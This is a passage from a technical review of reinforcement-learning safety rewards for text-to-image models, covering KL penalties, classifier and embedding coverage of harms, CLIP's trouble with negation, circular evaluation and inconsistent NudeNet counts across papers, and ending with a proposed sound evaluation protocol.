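Drift penalties are harder to use for safety than for image quality. When the goal is a prettier picture, the original model is a sensible anchor. When the goal is to stop it from drawing nudity, the original model's response to an unsafe prompt is exactly what has to change. He and colleagues give a formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β, which implies that for any two images A and B

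p(A) / p(B) = [p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. Suppose the original model is 99 times as likely to draw an explicit image as a clothed one, and developers want the clothed one to become 999 times as likely as the explicit one. The clothed image's reward must then be higher by β × ln(99 × 999), or about 11.5β. If the reward is a classifier's probability, the two images' rewards can differ by at most 1, so β would have to be below about 0.087. A larger β would preserve the unsafe behaviour along with the rest of the original model's behaviour. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this threshold would not carry over directly.

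A strong penalty on harmless prompts and a weak one on unsafe prompts would make more sense. *GARDO*'s selective penalty could have a similar effect if the extra reward models were other safety detectors, because it would then penalize images that fooled only the detector used in training. Neither idea has been tested with a safety reward.

Kumar and colleagues report that the KL divergence in their runs stayed below 0.05. They calculate it from the ratio between the current model and the one that generated the latest batch, so it shows only that each round of updates was small. It doesn't confirm their conclusion that the model didn't drift.

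An ensemble of classifiers is harder to exploit than a single classifier if its members miss different images. If one classifier misses 4% of unsafe images, another misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 0.4% of unsafe images will get past both. Classifiers that share training data or an underlying model such as CLIP will miss more of the same images.

How the detectors' scores are combined also matters. In Han and Lee's weighted risk score, an image that gets the maximum from NudeNet and zero from the moderation service scores 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so it counts as safe. Using the higher of the two scores would fix this, but a false alarm from either detector would then be enough to mark a safe image as unsafe.

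Retraining the classifier during the run addresses the problem most directly. Developers would collect images that the current generator produces, have people label the ones with suspiciously high scores, and train the classifier on its mistakes. ArtifactReward gives some reason to think this could work, since about 200 labelled images were enough to build a useful detector for a fault that existing rewards had missed. But Hong and colleagues did not update the detector as the generator adapted. Repeated retraining would need new labels each time, and scores from different versions of the classifier might not be comparable.

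Ba and colleagues automate part of this supervision by using a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse, then removing the reward responsible and returning to an earlier checkpoint. The same procedure could protect a safety run from structureless images, which are easy to see. It would be less reliable against nudity that the vision-language model also fails to detect.

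## Which harms each reward covers

Training does nothing to discourage a harm that the reward leaves out entirely, whereas a reward from a detector that misses some nudity still discourages most of it.

An embedding reward covers whatever its anchor phrases describe, provided the embedding model connects those phrases with the right images. A classifier covers the categories it has labels for and usually gives everything else a low risk score. The labels make a classifier's coverage easier to see, whereas a developer has to test whether a phrase such as "appropriate image" covers hate, cruelty and drug use.

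### SafeDiffusion-R1 across seven kinds of harm

Kumar and colleagues trained SafeDiffusion-R1 on prompts about nudity and composition, then used Q16 to grade its images for all seven I2P categories. The table below gives the percentage of images Q16 flagged. In the variant with unsafe anchors only, a single full stop replaces the five safe phrases. The last column gives the lowest rate among the older methods in the paper, which include AlignGuard, Safe Latent Diffusion, the concept-erasure methods Receler and SPM, and the steering method CASTEER.

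| I2P category | Original model | Main variant | Unsafe anchors only | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.02 | 30.74 | 22.5 (Safe Latent Diffusion) |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.12 | 39.56 | 21.7 (Receler) |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.33 | 32.01 | 27.1 (Receler) |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.86 | 36.83 | 15.88 (SPM) |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.60 | 27.18 | 20.7 (AlignGuard) |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.60 | 26.17 | 34.0 (CASTEER) |
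| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.00 | 40.44 | 17.61 (CASTEER) |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 | 25.58 (CASTEER) |

The main variant's rate fell by 81% for sexual prompts and by 63% to 75% for hate, violence, self-harm and shocking content, but only by about a third for harassment and illegal activity. Five older methods did at least slightly better on harassment, and three did better on illegal activity. Each category has several hundred prompts, so the 3.4-point gap between SafeDiffusion-R1 and Receler on harassment could be chance, but CASTEER's 8.4-point lead on illegal activity is too large to be explained by chance.

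The overall row leaves out AlignGuard because its figure can't be right. Kumar and colleagues list it at 19.82%, which is below all five of the category rates they give for it. The two missing categories would need negative rates to bring the average down that far. On the five categories that both methods report, AlignGuard averages 27.9% and SafeDiffusion-R1 19.2%, so SafeDiffusion-R1 still comes out ahead. (SPM's 15.88% for self-harm also looks doubtful, since its rates for sexual and shocking prompts were 52.5% and 69.1%.)

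### Two variants behind one abstract

The abstract's figures of 15 nudity detections and an 18.07% inappropriate-content rate come from different variants. The variant with 15 detections used only unsafe anchors, and its overall inappropriate-content rate was 33.43%. The totals overstate its advantage on nudity over the other variant, which had 31 detections, because nearly all of the difference comes from feet, bellies and armpits. Each variant had three detections of female breasts, genitalia or buttocks.

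Kumar and colleagues attribute the unsafe-anchor variant's poor results on other harms to an overly restrictive reward. A simpler explanation is that all three unsafe phrases are about sex, so without the safe phrases the direction has little to do with other harms. The variant did slightly worse than the original model on harassment and illegal activity, but the differences are small enough to be chance. These results suggest that a direction can work well for one harm without reducing another.

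Adding the safe phrases lowered the rate by 14 to 16 points in five categories, by 12 for shocking content and by 21 for self-harm. The reductions are fairly even across categories rather than concentrated in the harms the phrases name, which suggests a general shift towards pictures that Q16 classifies as acceptable. Q16 relies on CLIP embeddings, as the reward does, so the two may partly share the same criteria for an acceptable picture.

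### How far the training generalised

The reward used by Kumar and colleagues covers violence as well as nudity. Two of its five safe phrases are "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so the fall in violence isn't wholly unexpected. They describe these results as strong generalisation because the unsafe prompts in training were all about nudity.

However, naming a harm in the phrases doesn't seem to have mattered much. The rate for violence prompts fell by 63%, about as much as the rates for hate (64%) and self-harm (67%), which none of the phrases mention. Broad wording such as "wholesome" and "appropriate" may have caused most of the reduction.

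Another possible reason is that I2P's categories describe the prompts, not the images. Q16 only labels each image as appropriate or inappropriate, so an image for a violence prompt can count as inappropriate because it shows a naked person, even if it contains no violence. Removing nudity alone would then lower the "violence" rate. This could explain why the variant with only unsafe anchors cut that rate from 46.3% to 32.01%. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many images in each category contained nudity, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from removing it.

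Training on nudity prompts clearly reduced the number of images Q16 flags for other kinds of prompt. It is less clear whether the model now generates fewer violent images, and the improvement for harassment and illegal activity is modest however the results are interpreted.

### Phrases that contain "no"

Listing harms after the word "no" is risky with a CLIP-type model. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) gave such models multiple-choice questions about what an image contains. On one image collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was present, but 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. The paper attributes this below-chance result partly to the design of the test. Many questions had no correct statement of what was present, and the models then tended to pick a sentence such as "This image does not include a dog" for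 a picture of a dog, apparently because it mentioned the right animal.

The likely cause is the training data. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of captions, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions containing it often don't match their images. Even the large versions of CLIP typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly indistinguishable embeddings, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). HPSv2 is fine-tuned from one of these large models.

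If HPSv2 has the same weakness, the safe phrases could make violent images look safer. Here are invented similarities for a bloody battlefield and a family picnic:

| Safe phrase | Battlefield | Picnic |
|---|---|---|
| "a safe" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "a non-violent, non-sexual image" | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons" | 0.26 | 0.14 |
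| "appropriate image" | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Neither picture is sexual, so suppose both have an average similarity of 0.10 to the unsafe phrases. The battlefield then gets the higher safety score because the model matches it to "gore" and "weapons" despite the word "no". Without the two negated phrases, the average similarity to the safe phrases would be 0.12 for the battlefield and about 0.157 for the picnic, so the picnic would rank as safer.

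This problem affects nudity less. The safe phrases mention nudity too, but all three unsafe phrases describe it without negation and probably outweigh them. No unsafe phrase mentions violence, so nothing would offset the error for violent images.

The Q16 results don't show whether HPSv2 makes this mistake. SafeDiffusion-R1 became less likely to produce flagged images for violence prompts, but its training included no prompts written to elicit violence, so the reward rarely compared a violent image with a peaceful one. The error would matter more if a developer added violent prompts to the training. The research on negation also deals mostly with ordinary objects, and a model may handle "non-violent" differently from "no gore".

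Researchers have tried to fix negation by fine-tuning CLIP on captions that contain it. *Know "No" Better* reports that a text encoder trained this way also helped image generators handle negated prompts. But *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved despite such efforts, and *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* found that some fine-tuned models began to associate text with unrelated images. A much easier fix for a safety reward is to put "gore" and "weapons" in the unsafe list and describe the safe side without negation.

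### What the classifiers label

Most classifiers that researchers have used as safety rewards cover only sexual content. NudeNet, for example, gives a perfect score to an image of a stabbing if everyone in it is clothed. Vysotskyi and colleagues used a single "not safe for work" probability, so a developer can't tell which harm it reflects. Newer guard models, including LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2, sort images into several categories of harm, but none of the experiments described so far used one as a reward.

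Han and Lee's risk score is the broadest of these classifier rewards because it combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service. But OpenAI's guide to the service lists thirteen categories, and only six apply to images: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. The categories for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors apply only to text, so an image submitted without text scores 0 in them, whatever it shows. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which introduced image scoring, OpenAI said it was working to extend image scoring to more categories, but the current guide lists the same six.

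The next table compares I2P's categories with what each signal names.

| I2P category | SafeDiffusion-R1's eight phrases | NudeNet | OpenAI's image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Not named | No | No |
| Harassment | Not named | No | No |
| Violence | Named only in negated form | No | Yes |
| Self-harm | Not named | No | Yes |
| Sexual | Named | Exposed body parts | Yes |
| Shocking | Gore, in negated form | No | Graphic violence |
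| Illegal activity | Weapons, in negated form | No | No |

Even this may overstate what Han and Lee had available. They name the model "text-moderation-latest" and say they accessed it in February 2026. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page describes the model as text-only, and its *Deprecations* page gives October 27, 2025 as the shutdown date. The name still appears on the *Moderations* reference page, so requests may have gone through after that date, but the model could not have scored pictures.

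Han and Lee probably used the newer model, "omni-moderation-latest", and reported the wrong name. A text model given only the prompts would have returned the same score whatever the controller did to the image, so more than half of the risk score could never have fallen. The saved scores they plan to release should show which model they used.

Han and Lee's way of combining the two detectors also weakens coverage of violence. If nobody in the picture is undressed, NudeNet adds nothing to the risk score. The moderation score has a weight of 0.6, so it must then exceed about 0.83 (0.5 / 0.6) for the image to count as inappropriate. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. If that score were 0.82, the frame's risk score would be 0.49, and their method would count it as safe.

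### Han and Lee's results by category

Han and Lee trained their controller on 200 prompts from each I2P category and tested it on 100 others from each, except for hate, which had only 47 left. The figures below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and give the share of images with a risk score above 0.5.

| I2P category | Original | SAFREE | Controller | Original, adversarial | Controller, adversarial |
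|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Harassment | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Violence | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Sexual | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Shocking | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Illegal activity | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

On ordinary prompts, the controller cut the rate by 46% for hate and by 53% to 57% for every other category. Harassment and illegal activity improved as much as sexual content, even though neither detector has an image label for them. With that caveat, coverage looks much more even than SafeDiffusion-R1's.

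The categories again classify the prompts. If the moderation service scored images, a picture for an illegal-activity prompt could only exceed 0.5 by showing nudity, violence or self-harm. A picture of someone forging a passport would score close to zero before and after training. In that case, the fall from 0.33 to 0.15 reflects less nudity, violence or self-harm in images for those prompts, and almost nothing can be inferred from it about pictures of forgery.

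The controller's lead over SAFREE in the separate categories is too small to interpret. With 100 prompts, a difference of 0.01 is one image, and the largest lead in the table is 0.04. (The three ordinary figures for hate can't come from 47 prompts with one image each, since 19 flagged images would give 0.40 and 20 would give 0.43, but never 0.41. Han and Lee may have used a different number of images for that row.)

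Han and Lee acknowledge that a single correction per step may not be enough for a prompt that combines several unsafe concepts. A broader classifier would not remove this limit, because the classifier affects only the strength of the correction.

### Adding a new harm

Suppose a developer wants SafeDiffusion-R1 to cover violence as well as nudity. Adding "a bloody wound" to the unsafe phrases takes seconds, but one direction then has to represent both harms. Let u₁ be the direction away from nudity and u₂ the direction away from violence, each of length 1. If the two are at right angles and count equally, the combined direction is

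v = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

A unit vector that combines two unrelated harms equally has a component of 1/√2, or about 0.71, along each. With seven unrelated harms, each component would be 1/√7, or about 0.38, and a steering strength of 0.5 would move the target by only 0.19 along each harm before rescaling. Real harms overlap, so the components would probably shrink less than this. A developer could also raise the steering strength, at the risk of over-correcting.

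The harms can also cancel out, which is a more serious problem. A prompt for a massacre in which everyone is fully dressed might score +0.3 along u₁ and −0.2 along u₂. Its combined text score is (0.3 − 0.2) / √2, or about +0.07, so SafeDiffusion-R1 would treat the prompt as safe and reward whichever image showed the massacre most faithfully. Image scores are averaged in the same way, so less nudity can offset more blood.

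Keeping a separate direction for each harm would prevent this. The developer could calculate a text score for each direction and steer away from every harm with a negative score. Kumar and colleagues use a single direction throughout. Their broadest run, which added more than 30,000 prompts covering harassment, shocking content and other harms, had a reported nudity rate of 0.5%. They don't break that run down by category in their tables, so it is unclear whether the added prompts reduced the harms they covered.

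A classifier needs labelled images of the new harm, which cost money, but it can score each harm separately. With separate scores for nudity and violence, the developer can use the higher one as the risk, so an improvement in one can't hide a deterioration in the other. The developer can also set a different threshold for each. With OpenAI's service, those thresholds may need recalibration because the company plans to keep upgrading its moderation model.

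A safety system can also combine labels with an embedding model. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder, using prompts that people have labelled malicious or benign. They argue that CLIP's embedding space isn't suited to recognising adversarially edited prompts. Their system compares a new prompt with groups of stored examples, one group for each concept, such as violence or sexual content. It checks prompts and edits images rather than supplying a reward, but a reward could use the same arrangement. A new harm would then get its own group of examples instead of being averaged with other harms.

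### Harms that depend on context

All of these rewards are computed from the image alone or from the image and its prompt. An image that is harmless in one setting and harmful in another therefore gets the same reward in both if the prompt is the same.

Deception is the clearest case of a harm that the image and prompt may not reveal. A realistic photograph of a flooded street could illustrate a novel or accompany a false news report. The picture can be the same for both uses, and a person planning the false report need not mention it in the prompt. A reward that penalised realistic floods would prevent both uses.

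A hateful symbol is easier to recognise but still hard to judge, because a swastika may appear on a propaganda poster, in a museum display or on a Hindu temple. A classifier could learn some of these distinctions from labelled images, since the surroundings are often visible, but OpenAI's service doesn't score images for hate. A reward based on an unsafe phrase such as "a Nazi flag" would probably penalise both the poster and the museum display. Steering's reward takes the prompt into account, which helps if the prompt mentions a history textbook, but anyone can add those words to a request for propaganda.

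The harm in depicting a real person depends on who the person is and whether they consented to the picture. A picture of a politician in a hospital bed can look much like a picture of an invented patient. CLIP has probably learned the faces of some famous people from captions, so an embedding reward that uses their names might discourage pictures of them, but it would not recognise a private individual. A classifier would need reference photographs of everyone it was meant to protect.

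Age is only partly visible in an image, because adults can look young and drawings are often ambiguous. OpenAI's label for sexual content involving minors applies only to text, and only approved organisations can use its separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material. Reinforcement learning is also a poor fit for this harm, because a developer can't responsibly produce abuse images to penalise them. Removing sexual content in general, cleaning the original training data and blocking requests don't require producing such images.

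### Art, medicine and news

A reward can also cover more than the intended harms. On I2P, SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced detections of exposed feet, bellies and armpits from 342 to 27, and of male chests from 46 to 1. Many of these detections presumably came from images of naked people, so part of the drop is what Kumar and colleagues wanted. But the 92% drop for feet, bellies and armpits suggests that the model now covers people up more than a rule against nudity requires. Prompts for swimmers, dancers or yoga classes would test this.

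The anchor phrases make such effects likely. "PG-rated" describes films that children may watch with some parental guidance, and much legitimate work for adults doesn't meet that standard. If the reward responds to "no weapons" as intended, it also penalises museum armour, hunting scenes and photographs of soldiers. The text score offers little protection, since a request for a Renaissance Venus or a diagram of a breast examination may well be closer to the unsafe phrases than to the safe ones.

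Classifiers have the same problem when their labels describe only what is visible, as NudeNet's do. OpenAI's definition of sexual content excludes sex education and wellness. Its definition of violence covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, with no exception for journalism or history. OpenAI advises developers to treat its classifier's scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, but in reinforcement learning the score changes the model automatically unless the developer adds exceptions.

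Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety filters and nudity detectors wrongly blocked up to 99% of images without sexual content. This figure is second-hand and describes the worst case, not a typical error rate. False alarms matter more in a reward than in a filter. A filter's mistake blocks one user's image, and the user usually knows it, but a reward that consistently makes the same mistake trains the generator to avoid the subject for everyone. Users then see only a picture that isn't quite what they asked for.

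The usual tests would miss much of this, because a model could lose the ability to draw surgery or classical nudes without a noticeable change in its GenEval or COCO scores. A better test would use prompts from art teachers, doctors and picture editors, who would judge whether the images were still usable. The developer could then use labelled examples of acceptable nudity and violence to teach a classifier what to allow. With an embedding reward, the developer would have to find phrases that express the distinction, and the embedding of "a tasteful nude" may be very close to that of "explicit sexual content and nudity".

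## Whether the reported safety gains are measured independently

Automated detectors produce almost every safety result in this field. If the same detector also supplied the training reward, the evaluation is circular. Training pushes the generator towards images that the detector scores as safe, so the scores improve whether or not the images have become safer.

Switching detectors to measure safety gains helps only to the extent that the new detector makes different mistakes from the one behind the reward. As a simplified example, suppose an image's reward is its actual safety plus an error, and that safety and error are unrelated and vary equally from image to image. Images whose reward is 2 points above average will then be, on average, only 1 point safer, and the other point is error. The detector behind the reward would show a gain of 2, while one with unrelated errors would show the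 correct gain of 1. A detector with equally large errors that correlate at 0.5 with those of the reward would show a gain of 1.5.

### What supplied each reward and what graded it

| Result | Safety part of the reward | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldDiff, nudity | NudeNet | NudeNet |
| Han and Lee's controller, main metric | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service | The same combined score |
| Han and Lee's controller, extra check | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service | Q16 |
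| ForceForget, nudity | A public pornography classifier and CLIP | NudeNet |
| Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning, nudity | A public NSFW detector | NudeNet |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, nudity | HPSv2 | NudeNet |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, seven harms | HPSv2 | Q16 |

Han and Lee's main metric is as circular as ShieldDiff's, because the reward for each finished image subtracts the same risk score that the metric uses. Their significance tests against SAFREE also use this training score. The tests therefore support the claim that the controller lowers the score more than SAFREE does, which is narrower than the claim that its images are safer.

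Vysotskyi and colleagues describe their nudity evaluation as independent of the reward, which is fair, although two models trained to recognise nudity could still miss the same kinds of picture. NudeNet detected 17 female breasts after training, which illustrates the value of a second detector. If those detections are correct, the reward's detector may have passed some of the images. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could learn to score well on the reward without losing the concept.

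The nudity result for SafeDiffusion-R1 has the most independent grader. NudeNet detects exposed body parts in regions of an image, whereas HPSv2 compares a whole image with a text and was not trained on nudity labels. If Kumar and colleagues also used NudeNet to choose the steering strength, the grading is slightly less independent, but tuning a single number leaves far less room to exploit the grader than thousands of training updates do.

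### Han and Lee's check with Q16

To rule out circularity, Han and Lee graded the same methods again with Q16. The figures are the share of images that Q16 flagged.

| Generator and prompts | Original | SAFREE | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary I2P | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, ordinary I2P | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
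| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, ordinary I2P | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adversarial | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The controller's average lead over SAFREE across the six rows grows from 1.7 points to 3.2 under Q16. If circular grading had inflated that lead, it should have shrunk, because SAFREE never trained against NudeNet or the moderation service. With 647 ordinary prompts and one image for each, the fall from 0.43 to 0.20 is about nine standard errors. The controller's three-point lead over SAFREE on the same prompts is about 19 images, which could be due to chance if the two sets of images are independent.

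Taken at face value, the Q16 results are the best evidence that the controller's gain isn't an artefact of its own detectors, but they are oddly regular. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the paper lists rates for the original generator and five competing methods on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. All 24 of these rates are exactly 0.02 higher under Q16 than under the main metric. The controller's own four rates each differ by 0.01, three lower under Q16 and one higher.

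Detectors this different would normally disagree by varying amounts, especially across methods that suppress different kinds of content. Han and Lee attribute the differences to Q16's decision boundary and the harms it covers, which could explain a gap but is unlikely to explain a constant one. A processing or reporting error is possible. The constant offset also accounts for most of the growth in the controller's lead. Releasing Q16's label for each image would settle the question. Until someone can check those labels, the held-out result deserves less confidence than its size suggests.

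A rate of 0.20 is not low, even if it is correct. If images are independent, a batch of 25 contains at least one flagged image more than 99% of the time. Han and Lee also report the average of the highest score in each batch of 25. Under Q16, this average falls from 0.96 to 0.67 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ordinary prompts, so the worst image in a typical batch still scores well above 0.5.

Q16 flagged between 28% and 35% of the controller's images under the three attacks that Han and Lee used to test the safety probe.

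### What Q16 has in common with the steering reward

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting introduced Q16 in 2022 to help people document image collections. The name refers to a question in a standard questionnaire for datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive or disturbing. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and used prompt tuning, which replaced written descriptions with two learned vectors in the embedding space, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. They trained these vectors on photographs that people had rated for how moral or immoral the content seemed.

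To classify a new image, Q16 checks which of the two vectors is closer to the image's embedding z_I. With both vectors scaled to length 1, it calls the image appropriate when

z_I · (p_appropriate − p_inappropriate) > 0

Q16's score has the same form as z_I · v, the safety term in SafeDiffusion-R1's reward, but its direction comes from human ratings of photographs rather than from phrases.

If CLIP-type models generally place a staged wound and a real one close together, for example, neither direction can separate them. Training could then move the generator towards images that both directions wrongly score as safe, and Q16 scores would improve. The two classifiers still differ considerably, because fine-tuning has changed HPSv2's embeddings and nobody fitted the anchor phrases to the ratings used to train Q16.

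It would be fairly easy to measure how many errors the reward shares with the grader for the seven harms, by scoring a few thousand human-labelled images with both and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones. Until that is done, the fall from 48.9% to 18.07% across the seven harms is weaker evidence than the fall in nudity, because the nudity grader has so little in common with the reward.

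The overlap is less of a concern in Han and Lee's work. Their reward also contains CLIP-based terms for aesthetics and prompt matching, but neither is meant to measure safety. On an unsafe prompt, the matching term probably rewards unsafe images.

### Three counts for the same generator

A grader can be independent of the reward and still give numbers that don't carry over from one paper to another. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to respond to words such as "nudity" with pictures of clothed people. Like Kumar and colleagues and Vysotskyi and colleagues, they ran NudeNet on images for I2P's 4,703 prompts. All three papers give a detection threshold of 0.6. These are their counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before any safety training:

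| Exposed body part | Selective Amnesia | Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning | SafeDiffusion-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 214 | 148 | 129 |
| Bellies | 171 | 170 | 171 |
| Buttocks | 40 | 29 | 44 |
| Feet | 39 | 63 | 42 |
| Female breasts | 295 | 266 | 183 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 18 | 21 |
| Male breasts | 21 | 42 | 46 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 809 | 743 | 646 |

The highest total exceeds the lowest by 163 detections, more than five times the 31 that remain after SafeDiffusion-R1's training.

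A difference in threshold is unlikely to be the cause. The papers state the same value, and a lower threshold would raise the counts for every body part. Instead, the belly counts are practically identical, female breast counts fall from 295 to 183, and male breast counts rise from 21 to 46.

Random sampling probably contributes to the difference in counts. Heng and Soh generated one image per prompt with the random seeds that I2P supplies, while Kumar and colleagues don't give their seeds, and different seeds produce different pictures. But if detections were independent, chance would typically change the difference in female breast detections by about 22, and the actual difference is 112. Several detections can come from one image, which makes chance differences larger, though probably not five times larger.

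The remaining possible explanation is the detector itself. Heng and Soh cite a 2019 release of NudeNet, Kumar and colleagues cite one from 2022, and Vysotskyi and colleagues cite a separate version that another developer published in 2023. Citations don't prove which software each group ran, but the pattern fits a change of version. Heng and Soh noticed that their NudeNet often labelled male breasts as female, and a release that made this mistake less often would move detections from the female row to the male row. This would explain only a minority of the missing female detections, since the male count rises by just 25. Han and Lee specify version 3.4, and the other papers would have been much easier to compare if they had been as specific.

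The mismatch matters because papers appear to copy one another's results. Vysotskyi and colleagues list ten older methods in their nudity comparison. For eight of them, the count for every body part is the same as in Kumar and colleagues' paper, even though the two papers' counts for the original generator differ by 97 detections. Both papers probably took these eight rows from earlier work. Kumar and colleagues may therefore be comparing counts from different versions of NudeNet when they set their own 31 detections beside 18 for SAeUron.

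Selective Amnesia shows how much such counts can vary between papers. Heng and Soh counted 292 nudity detections for their own trained model, whereas Kumar and colleagues report 163 for the method. Kumar and colleagues also report 838 and 906 for two erasure methods, far above the unmodified generator's 646. Those two methods may have increased nudity, but inconsistent measurement could also explain the higher counts.

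Dividing each result by the baseline from the same paper removes part of the problem. SafeDiffusion-R1 leaves 4.8% of the baseline detections, Vysotskyi and colleagues' model 5.4%, and ForceForget (baseline 810) 4.7%. On this measure, the embedding reward and the two rewards that use classifiers are practically tied. Percentages can't correct for differences in which body parts each detector version counts, so these figures don't support a ranking either.

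### Errors that an independent detector can still make

Heng and Soh checked some of NudeNet's detections by eye and found that, of the 16 images from their trained model that it flagged for female genitalia, 10 actually showed them. The sample is small, and the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from a third to more than four fifths. The error rate still matters for SafeDiffusion-R1, where three detections of female breasts, genitalia or buttocks remain. With errors this common, the number of correct detections could easily be one or two.

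Like ShieldDiff's audit, their inspection covered only images that NudeNet had flagged, so it can't measure how much nudity the detector missed. Missed nudity is the more serious possible error after training.

NudeNet's totals also count body parts rather than images. In 1,000 images that the original generator made for the prompt "a photo of a naked person", NudeNet found 1,389 female breasts. A model that drew equally explicit images with fewer people in each would have a lower total. The share of images with at least one exposed part is easier to interpret.

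The choice of prompts can reverse a comparison. On I2P, Heng and Soh counted more nudity detections for Selective Amnesia (292) than for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (204), but on the explicit prompt they counted fewer (768 against 1,363). They found that the I2P prompts on which their model still produced nudity generally didn't mention it but referred to artistic styles or people associated with it. Training on a few explicit words apparently worked best for those words.

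Detectors can also score a broken picture as safe. In another experiment, Heng and Soh tried to stop the generator from producing Brad Pitt's face and graded the results with a public celebrity detector. Among images in which the detector found a face, the average probability it assigned to the face being Pitt's fell from 0.606 to 0.005 with Safe Latent Diffusion and to 0.075 with Selective Amnesia. They suspected that Safe Latent Diffusion scored so well because its faces were often distorted. ESD also scored well, but 35% of its images contained no detectable face, compared with 10% for the original generator. The detector was independent of all the training methods, but that didn't prevent misleading scores.

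The broadest evidence on detector errors comes from tests on labelled images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, on a new set of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, labelled as safe or unsafe across eleven categories of harm. It concluded that existing classifiers don't handle the full range of unsafe images well. It also found that classifiers were less effective because real and generated images differ in quality, style and layout. This is a particular concern for Q16, which was trained on photographs but is often used to grade generated images that imitate paintings or fantasy art.

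If a detector's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects its results:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that Q16 catches 80% of inappropriate images and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. The original generator's flagged rate of 48.9% would then correspond to a true rate of about 56%, and SafeDiffusion-R1's 18.07% to about 12%. The real improvement would be larger than the reported one, because false alarms would make up much of SafeDiffusion-R1's remaining flagged images.

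Now suppose training has changed the images so that Q16 catches only 40% of the inappropriate ones. The same 18.07% would then correspond to a true rate of about 27%. A single benchmark accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases, so the error rates have to be measured on images made by the trained generator.

### A minimal sound test

Human labels would provide those error rates, but neither Kumar and colleagues nor Han and Lee report using human raters to judge safety. Vysotskyi and colleagues mention human evaluation only as a way to make their approach more robust. Heng and Soh's inspection is useful but informal, and they too suggest human assessment as future work.

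A sound test would start by generating images from the original model, the trained model and every competitor, using the same prompts, seeds and sampler settings. The same version of each detector would then score all the images. This would eliminate copied baselines without requiring new labels.

The detectors should come from different model families. If the reward uses CLIP embeddings, NudeNet is a good choice for detecting nudity, but Q16 also uses CLIP, so it should be paired with a detector that doesn't when testing for other harms. If the reward comes from a classifier, the test should exclude that classifier and any model trained to reproduce its outputs. Researchers should use one detector to choose settings such as the steering strength and another to measure the final results.

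People would then label every image the detectors flagged and a random sample of those they passed, without knowing which model had produced each image. The sample has to be reasonably large. If 300 passed images contain nothing unsafe, researchers can be 95% confident only that the unsafe rate among all passed images is below about 1%. On I2P, 1% is 47 images, more than the total number of body parts NudeNet found after SafeDiffusion-R1's training. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels, although researchers could concentrate on the prompts most likely to produce unsafe images.

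The same test should include harmless prompts, both everyday scenes and borderline requests. Raters would judge whether each picture matches its prompt, which would also catch the distorted faces and missing people that fooled the celebrity detector.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the training several times from different random seeds. More test images reduce the uncertainty about one trained model, but they don't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Vysotskyi and colleagues say they combined results over three seeds, but their nudity comparison gives one whole number for each body part, with no measure of variation between seeds. Kumar and colleagues and Han and Lee report no repeated training runs. Even with three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, extending about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. With five runs it shrinks to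 about 1.2, which might be enough to tell whether a gap like the one between 31 and 40 detections comes from the reward or from chance variation between runs.

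## What each reward costs

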